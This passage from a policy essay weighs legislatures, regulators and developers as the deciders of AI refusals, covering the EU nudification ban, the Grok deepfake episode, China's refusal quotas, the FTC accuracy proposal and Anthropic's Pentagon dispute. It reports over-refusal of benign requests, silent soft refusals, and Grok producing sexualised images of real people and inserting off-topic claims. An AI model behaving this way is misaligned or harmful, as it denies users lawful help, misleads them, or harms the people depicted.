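The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two such bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of global turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

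The second ban is quite precise. It covers a realistic nude of a named politician, but not a cartoonish or physically impossible one, a nude of nobody in particular, or a realistic picture of someone whose intimate parts stay covered. The law also lets people change the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture. It does not require a developer's image model to refuse to draw a satirical cartoon of a naked minister.

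The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the law if it intended the system to produce forbidden material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A single forbidden image does not put the provider in breach. The preamble lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with data cleaning, filters and ways to report abuse. A business that deploys someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make the forbidden material.

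So the legislature has settled what is forbidden and left open how hard a developer must try to prevent it. The Commission will probably be the first to address that question. It has drafted guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Courts will rule on the question when someone contests a fine.

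In the United States, Congress has concentrated on what people do with the images. Besides setting a removal rule for platforms, the Take It Down Act made it a crime, from 19 May 2025, to "knowingly publish" such an image, whether real or forged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Someone who has a model make a fake nude and shows it to nobody therefore does not seem to commit this crime.

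If that Act were the only law, a model that answered every lawful request would have to make the fake nude, but state law may forbid it. In 2025, thirty states had laws explicitly covering sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, although the penalties varied and prosecution was uneven. Supporters of legal process can fairly say that legislatures should fill this gap, and that the EU has shown how.

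Those who would leave the judgment to legislatures and courts can also argue that a ban on outputs takes effect earlier than a removal rule. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members linked to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while many of the rest appeared in leftover search results or on pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a "nudifier" app. Shultz and colleagues criticize the EU's existing rules for applying only after the harm and relying on victims to find and report the images. A ban would require the model to refuse, and a refusal leaves no image to report. But most of the harm they describe is on small sites, often offshore, whose operators may ignore a European statute,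 and people can run open-weight models without the original developer's filters.

### The human rights version

Some advocates of legal process would test the laws themselves against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, and a state may restrict this freedom only on three conditions. First, the restriction must meet the standard of legality, so a published law must provide for it and be clear enough for people to follow. Second, it must serve a legitimate aim, which the treaty limits to protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Third, it must be necessary, which human rights lawyers take to mean that it works, that no milder measure would do and that the harm to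 speech is proportionate.

The EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images does well on this test. The rule is public, it protects the people in the pictures, and it excludes cartoons, images of consenting adults and nudes that show no identifiable person. The EU argues similarly in the preamble, under its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. GPT-5's refusal of "History of abortion" might serve the legitimate aim of protecting health, but it would do badly on legality and necessity.

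Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, assessed the policies of eight AI companies against human rights law. They found that rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague and did not state a legitimate aim, so most would fail the first two conditions. They were less critical on necessity, and saw signs that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were trying to refuse less often and to reflect a wider range of views.

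The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds states, however, and a developer could rewrite its usage policy to meet the covenant's test, with rules that are clear, serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate, while still deciding every case itself. Article 19 favours legislatures mainly because it requires restrictions on expression to be set by law. A company can publish clear rules but has no mandate from voters to make them.

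### Training models to follow the law

Kolt and colleagues want developers to design AI systems that follow the law, an approach they call legal alignment. They distinguish this from regulating the companies, which they also support. In its simplest form, a model obeys the rules that would bind a human doing the same job. If a user asks for an advertisement full of false claims, the model refuses because a human copywriter would be committing fraud, whether or not the fraud statute applies to machines. The law then covers far more, since legislatures need not ban each output separately. Recent statutes in California and New York contain a similar idea, referring to the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

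Legal methods can also help with rules that are not law. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system that is instructed to "respect privacy" and has a user who wants it to unmask anonymous social media accounts using public information. They think it should interpret the instruction as a judge interprets a vague statute, by comparing earlier cases and asking what the instruction was for. This would probably make a company's refusals more predictable, especially if the company published the earlier cases.

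Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that complements other approaches, and as necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. It does not require a model to answer every lawful request. A developer whose model refused everything illegal, plus a long list of things the developer chose itself, would still meet that bound. They also describe a research programme more than a working method. Several of the tests they cite for whether models obey the law cover narrow subjects, such as EU data protection.

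### Objections and replies

The usual objection is that law is too slow for a technology that changes every month. The EU ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents the member governments, introduced it in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law was published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The ban took effect in December, nine months after the Council introduced it, which is quick for a legislature but slow compared with a developer, who can change a filter in a day.

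*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. If they did, the bans had less of the deliberation that is supposed to make a statute better than a company's policy. A stronger reply to the complaint that law is slow is that much of it needs no update. Fraud was a crime long before chatbots, and a model that follows the law in general would apply new statutes and rulings as they came.

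Gaps in the law are a bigger problem. Explaining how to make a pathogen spread more easily may be legal in some countries, depending on what the speaker knows about the listener, but most people would still want a model to refuse. Legislators also wrote most laws with human limits in mind. A person might identify a few anonymous accounts in a week from public clues, while a model could work through thousands. Kolt and colleagues accept the general point that conduct harmless in a person can be harmful at a machine's speed and scale.

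Defenders of the strict rule can reply that legislatures deliberately leave a great deal of speech unregulated, and that a company overrules them if it refuses every request the law doesn't address. This argument is persuasive for requests about the history of abortion or a tobacco company's business plan. It fails for requests about pathogens, because the harm could occur before a legislature passes a statute, and no court could undo it. The strict rule needs an exception for severe and irreversible harm, and somebody has to decide what the exception covers until the legislature acts.

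It may also be unclear whose law applies. The user, the servers, the developer and a person pictured in the output may each be in a different country. Kolt and colleagues list all of these places as candidates and leave open who should choose among them. The choice can matter a great deal. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored six jurisdictions on how well they protect speech in generative AI, the United States came top with 93.8 per cent and China last with 12 per cent. In practice, though, online services already vary by country, as Facebook did when it blocked the insult to Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek in Austria. A model could likewise apply the law of the user's country, provided that one country's rules did not affect answers elsewhere.

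But local law may be unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find milder cases harder, and warn that systems which choose the laws they follow could erode the rule of law. They consider falling back on international human rights as one response. China's requirement that AI content reflect "core socialist values" would surely fail the Article 19 test, but no Chinese court is likely to say so. The developer would then have to decide whether to obey, which is the kind of judgment that legal process was meant to take away from it. The argument is therefore much stronger in countries with free elections and independent courts.

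A model that automatically obeys every legal ban removes a traditional check on bad laws. People have long published forbidden material to challenge a ban in court. If the model always refuses, there is nobody to prosecute, so a developer or user would have to be willing to sue first to create a test case.

Many laws also depend on facts that a model cannot check. The EU ban, for example, applies to a realistic nude if the person in it did not consent, but the model has only a photograph and the user's claim to be that person. A court can call witnesses, but the model has to decide at once. Legislators can make this easier by defining forbidden outputs by their content alone. The ban on child sexual abuse material comes close, since it has very few exceptions, which include police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

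The European Union expects the provider of a system intended for making intimate images of real adults to have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not think this worth the trouble. Under the ban, it risks a large fine if its safeguards let too much through but no penalty for refusing too much, so it will probably decline all such requests. A woman who wants a lawful nude picture of herself would then have to find a specialised service and prove her consent, or go without.

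## The case for direction by ministries and regulators

People who favour direction by ministries and regulators want officials to be able to act within days. After users of the social network X made sexual images of real people in great numbers with the chatbot Grok, India's IT ministry wrote to X within days, on 2 January 2026. The EU's ban on such AI-generated images took effect about eleven months later, in December 2026.

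On this view, the legislature gives a ministry or an independent regulator a power in general terms. Officials then decide what models must refuse, or must not suppress, without waiting for a court to find a particular output unlawful. Britain's Ofcom, which supervises broadcasters and online services, is an example of a regulator independent of ministers. A court gets involved only if the company challenges the officials' decision.

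Speed matters most to the people shown in fake nudes. A woman who finds one of herself online could sue, but she would have to find out who made it, pay a lawyer and wait, while people went on using the same model to make fake nudes of other women. An official can go straight to the company and demand that it change the model.

Officials can also find out things that outsiders cannot. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about why GPT-5 had started refusing "History of abortion". A company that Ofcom is investigating must answer the regulator's requests for information accurately and on time or face a fine. A regulator with a similar power over chatbots could ask for the filter settings and the instructions to reviewers. Staff who examined such cases every day would probably get better at telling a poor safeguard from an unlucky failure than a judge who sees one in ten years.

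Ministers are also more accountable than developers. Nobody elected the people who write OpenAI's rules, whereas a minister who demands too many or too few refusals has to answer questions in parliament, and voters can remove the government. This accountability is weaker when orders are confidential, as India's blocking orders are, because voters cannot object to an order they never hear about.

### The Grok images

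In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the xAI model built into X, to put her in a bikini or take off her clothes. Grok posted the result publicly under the photograph. Some of the pictures were of children. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those were of people who presented as women. These figures do not show how many of the pictures were illegal, since a bikini picture may show a willing adult or nobody real.

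On 2 January Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of India's upper house, complained to the IT minister. The same day, the ministry wrote to X, telling it to remove the unlawful images, review how Grok handled prompts and generated pictures, and report its actions within 72 hours. The ministry warned that X could lose its safe harbour and face prosecution if it failed to comply, though it is disputed whether a safe harbour covers a chatbot's own output. Unlike the notices officials send through the Sahyog portal, which deal with existing posts, this letter also covered what Grok would produce in future, so it in effect required the model to refuse some requests.

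X at first put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). That policy punishes people afterwards and does not require Grok to refuse anything. The Indian ministry gave X until 7 January and found its reply inadequate. By 11 January, officials had told Indian news agencies that X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked Grok altogether, which protected women but also cut off everyone who used it for other purposes. Both restored access within about a month.

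On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, paying or not. It also said it would stop people from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. The new refusal came within two weeks of the Indian letter, before any regulator had found X in breach of anything. Officials deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because victims, journalists and several governments were all pressing X at once.

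Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of illegal content and harm to children, and took the steps that Britain's Online Safety Act requires. The regulator says it is not a censor and does not tell platforms to remove particular posts, according to the technology news site DIGIT. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must first send X a provisional decision with the evidence and consider the company's reply. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

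Ofcom called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but carried on investigating. Nine months later, on 14 October, Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the investigation as open. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, is conducting a separate investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* by the law firm CMS.

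The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. The proceedings concern the Act's rules on risk, which RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* summarises. The Commission was asking whether X had considered the spread of illegal content before it put Grok's image tools on the network. The EU's legislators, rather than the Commission, decided which images a model must refuse when they introduced the ban.

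The Grok case supports the claim that officials can act quickly, but the quick results came from warnings. Formal decisions, with evidence and a right of reply, have been slow. Defenders of regulators can fairly say that the warnings worked only because a fine might follow, but a company that gives in to a warning never gets a ruling on whether the official was right. The lack of a ruling hardly matters here, since few people would defend using AI to undress strangers in images, but it would matter a great deal if the ministry had objected to a cartoon of the prime minister.

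Regulators must also work within the powers the legislature has given them. British law treats an AI picture shared on a social network like any other post. But a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Ofcom could therefore act over AI pictures on X, but not over dangerous medical advice from such a chatbot.

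A regulator can also set requirements for a whole industry before the next scandal. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Every company in scope had to prepare, including those that no victim had complained about.

### How China specifies refusals

In China, officials specify what a model must refuse and how often. The Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which have applied to services for the public since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires upholding core socialist values and forbids content that, among other things, incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image, undermines national unity or spreads ethnic hatred, obscenity or harmful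 false information.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots, to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a Chinese national standards committee published in February 2024, sets numerical limits for refusals. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider draws up at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set has to include questions about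 China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

A limit on refusals is a good idea that other countries could adopt, and the EU's ban doesn't include one. In China, though, the limit does little for free expression, because the answers must also conform to Article 4. A model that answers a question about Taiwan with the government's position would pass because it has not refused.

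### American orders against "woke AI"

American officials have mostly pushed in the other direction, against models that withhold things or slant their answers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its complaints is that a model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor may be able to meet the second requirement by disclosing any ideological judgments in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

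This order governs what the government buys, and even states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, went further by targeting state laws on AI. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order's main example was Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems.

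The FTC published its answer as a proposal in July 2026, after a vote of two to none. The proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the Commission applies this test to AI. Companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what the user asks, faithfully and accurately, so customers expect this. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another aim misleads them, even if it never makes a false statement in an advertisement.

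The FTC's example of deception is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary errors, or hallucinations, do not count as deception, although a company could still get into trouble for understating how often they occur.

A company could avoid liability by clearly telling customers that it puts other objectives ahead of those they asked for or would expect, according to a summary credited to the FTC in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later marketing contradicts. More surprising objectives would require more prominent and persistent disclosure. Arnold & Porter note that it is unclear whether a company could meet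 the requirement just by saying that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

The proposal hardly affects a model that openly declines, since the user knows that the answer is missing. Soft refusals are much closer to what the FTC describes. If DeepSeek had led users to expect faithful copying, its model did what the FTC objects to when it substituted its own passage about Taiwan. But a model that quietly leaves the dangerous step out of an answer about explosives also pursues an aim its user did not choose. The developer would have to argue that reasonable users expect this omission, and the FTC would be the first to decide whether to accept that argument.

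Compliance with state law would be no defence, and the FTC argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive consumers. The Commission fears that developers will alter their models' answers if Colorado can hold them liable for discrimination by their customers. Critics say that the FTC misreads the Colorado law, which legislators revised in May 2026. From January 2027 the law will cover systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers will be liable only for uses that they intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

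At the end of August 2026, a month after the deadline for comments, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would not create new law. A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*.

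### Objections to the proposal

The best argument for the FTC is that people increasingly rely on chatbots for financial, legal and medical information and cannot see how a company has shaped the answers. The think tank FDD makes this point in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) and treats the integrity of AI systems as a matter of consumer protection. The FTC can also say that it requires companies to be honest about their aims but doesn't dictate any model's answers, and that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

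Three American digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), want the Commission to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no neutral model exists for a developer to distort. After its initial training on text, a model is of little practical use, and making it useful requires choosing which answers are better. They think the First Amendment protects these choices much as it protects a newspaper's, and they ask readers to imagine an agency that made newspapers print a warning whenever it thought their reporting served an ideology.

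A company can lie about what it has deliberately trained its model to do even if it has no neutral baseline, so the point about neutrality, though true, does not defeat the proposal. The three groups themselves say that ordinary deception law may apply if a company promises one thing and secretly designs another. Their disagreement with the proposal is over what companies have promised.

The FTC has thin evidence of what consumers expect, and its proposal cites no survey on the question. The proposal's footnotes quote xAI advertising Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic describing Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out, these are different promises. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, points out that under the FTC's own precedents, it may infer an implied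 claim from an advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement. Sayyed objects that the Commission has derived one promise for the whole industry from many companies' different marketing.

The three groups' objection to the disclosure is also strong. American law lets the government make companies state uncontroversial facts, but a developer required to announce that it has put ideology before accuracy would have to present the FTC's opinion of its product as its own. The groups suggest that Congress or the states could instead require factual disclosures, such as the system prompt, which already exists and can be published without stating an opinion. This would only partly help users, because a developer can also shape answers in training, which the system prompt does not show.

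They also doubt that the standard would be neutral. The ideas criticized in Executive Order 14319 include critical race theory and "transgenderism", and the FTC's examples concern "equity" and historical injustice. They warn that a later Commission could use the same power against models whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked. The objection also comes from outside the left. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, told the agency that it must not become the "Federal Truth Commission", according to *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026).

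The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) objects in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the problem may not exist. Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with measurements by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that models more often refuse to help criticise repressive governments. This is a reason to think that the FTC chose its target for political reasons, but not to forbid the proposal, since an agency may reasonably warn companies before anyone is hurt. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the FTC announcement that the final policy would advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, which did little to dispel the impression of a political motive. Supporters of executive direction would rightly call this accountability to an elected president, but it also means that the standard for an honest answer could change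 at the next election.

### Where direction becomes jawboning

To direct a company lawfully, an official uses a power that the legislature has granted, puts the demand and the reasons in writing, and lets the company contest the demand before an independent body. A jawboning official relies on a threat instead, as the New York regulator allegedly did in *Vullo*. An older American case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), is closer to the FTC's proposal. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban anything, but distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

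Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that the FTC's proposal would work the same way. The Commission concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. A cautious developer will therefore give answers the agency is unlikely to question. They also point out that the government has taken no action against xAI, although Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects.

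Another of their examples is weaker. They suggest that an FTC inquiry into "censorship" by technology platforms led Meta to loosen its rules on hateful speech, but Meta announced that change in January 2025, a month before the inquiry began. As *Murthy* showed, a suspicion that official pressure changed a company's rules is hard to prove.

By these criteria, Ofcom's investigation of X is lawful direction, because an Act of Parliament sets out the power, the procedure and the right of reply. The Indian letter of 2 January is harder to classify. The ministry put its demands in writing, relied on published rules and was mostly concerned with images that are illegal anyway. But it gave X three days to answer and threatened it with the loss of its safe harbour, which only a court could have decided. India's later three-hour deadline for removals leaves even less time to object.

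China's rules show that a proper legal form is not enough. The government publishes them, and a provider can look up the required refusal rate, but the rules don't limit forbidden subjects to a narrow list, and no independent court can remove a subject.

Government contracts are the hardest case for this distinction. A government may choose which models it buys, and even critics of Executive Order 14319 accept that it may well be lawful for that reason. But most developers train one model for many customers, so a condition in a federal contract can change the answers everyone gets. If an official threatens a developer's other business because of what its model refuses to do, the contract becomes a means of coercion. Anthropic has accused the US government in court of something like this.

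## The case for leaving the judgment to developers

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in an email that the limits the company wanted on military use of its Claude models came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the email. People who would let developers decide what a model refuses argue from this kind of knowledge. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and a legislator who wanted to know where it fails would have had to ask the company.

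A developer can also act before anybody is hurt. It can refuse requests about pathogens without waiting for a statute. If users find a new way to get bomb instructions out of a model, the company will probably notice before any official does.

Customers who dislike a developer's refusals can go elsewhere. When Microsoft's Copilot blocked El Touny's request for a summary about the war in Gaza, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all wrote one. A statute that forbade such summaries would have bound all four companies, and so affected everybody in the country, until the legislature repealed it. This is perhaps the best argument for developers, because it doesn't require them to be wise. When a company makes a mistake, its users lose the time it takes to open another chatbot.

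### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the authority

Both companies keep final authority over what their models refuse but delegate much of the rest, first to the business that deploys the model and then to the user. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec starts from the principle that the model should be faithful to what people intend, and it treats their instructions as usually the best evidence of that intent. When the instructions don't cover a situation, the model is supposed to use judgment.

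Anthropic's January 2026 constitution names the same three parties and ranks them in roughly the same order of trust, though it says this is not a strict hierarchy. Claude should follow a business's odd instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, and a sensible new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. But no business can stop Claude from telling users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. The constitution also says that Claude should not give a watered-down answer while pretending it is a full one, which in principle rules out many soft refusals.

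Anthropic also gives up some of its own authority. A short list of prohibitions, such as the one on serious help with biological weapons, binds everyone, including the company. Claude may decline a seriously unethical instruction from Anthropic, which leaves part of the judgment to the model. If the training works, Claude can deal sensibly with requests that no rule-writer foresaw, but if it fails, Claude will refuse things for reasons that nobody at the company approved.

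Neither document gives governments a rank of their own, so an agency that uses a general-purpose model would ordinarily count as one more business customer. (Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company makes others for specialised uses.)

### A free speech right to shape the answers

In the United States, developers may also have a constitutional right to decide what their models say. The argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about two state laws on social networks. Florida had barred large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas had barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Both states said the platforms discriminated against conservatives.

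The Supreme Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of sites like Facebook and had not considered what else the laws covered, such as private messages. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also gave the lower courts guidance on the feeds. She wrote that a platform deciding which posts to display, and in what order, is making "expressive choices" protected by the First Amendment, and that a state may not override them to achieve a better balance of opinion. She relied partly on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the court held that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised.

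Brown explains how this reasoning extends to AI. If a platform expresses itself by banning certain kinds of post, a developer arguably does the same by preventing its chatbot from writing certain kinds of text. Brown quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who point out that developers train models to produce some kinds of content and avoid others. On this view, a law that made Claude write a campaign speech for every candidate who asked would resemble the one Florida tried to impose on the *Miami Herald*.

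However, three justices in *Moody* regarded Kagan's discussion of the feeds as non-binding, since the court had not needed it to send the cases back. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether any human would have made an expressive choice if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left it to work out which posts those were. Some refusals closely resemble her example. If nobody at OpenAI decided that GPT-5 should refuse "History of abortion", it is hard to say what the company was expressing.

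Brown raises a more basic doubt about whether moderation rules are expression at all. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expressive if the person means to convey a message and the audience would recognise it. Users may not see any message in a platform's rule against spam, or in a guardrail that stops a chatbot conversation from becoming too sexual, and may simply think that is how the product works.

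Developers can answer that the Supreme Court has not always required a clear message. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group without having to show that the parade as a whole had a particular message. A newspaper that drops a story also sends its readers no message, since they never hear about it. So *Spence* probably does not defeat the claim, but Brown's doubt is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of refusal. A developer that won't let its model write racist jokes is taking a position that people can recognise and dispute, whereas a filter that catches bomb recipes is more like a safety device, such as the guard on a circular saw.

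Even a firm right to free speech would only keep American governments from interfering with developers' decisions. It would not mean that developers judge well, and companies have claimed free speech for dubious purposes before. Brown mentions firms that invoked the First Amendment to sell patients' prescription records or to avoid showing the full price of airline tickets.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

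Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a developer can impose its own limits on a government customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the district court, Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the public models. The Pentagon could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

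At first the Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address", so the lawfulness of a use was only weak evidence that it was acceptable.

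The Pentagon said in February that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was more about who had the authority to rule out those uses than about what Claude would do.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to drop the restrictions. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the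 second implies that it is essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal paperwork is dated 3 March, four days later. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

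### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) explained that the designation that court was reviewing rested on a 2018 law about federal purchasing, while a separate designation rested on an older statute about military systems. The federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenges to the designation under the older statute, the President's order and Hegseth's announcement.

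Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures on 26 March. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had stretched the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

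The government's evidence was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo. The official who wrote it complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. On 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, the same official emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said that they were "very close here", something officials would not usually do with a company they suspected of sabotage.

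### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more deferential to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war.

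On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) excerpts at length. He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether the model would work when needed.

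The two rulings differ on why the government acted. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety, but he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the sequence of events supports him. The Pentagon hired Anthropic even though the company had called for limits on military AI for years. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and Hegseth acted only when they failed.

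Lin had rejected much the same argument a month earlier. Under the test she applied, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. But the government had told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Accepting the clause would not have removed that fear, so it is hard to believe that rejecting it was the whole reason for the designation.

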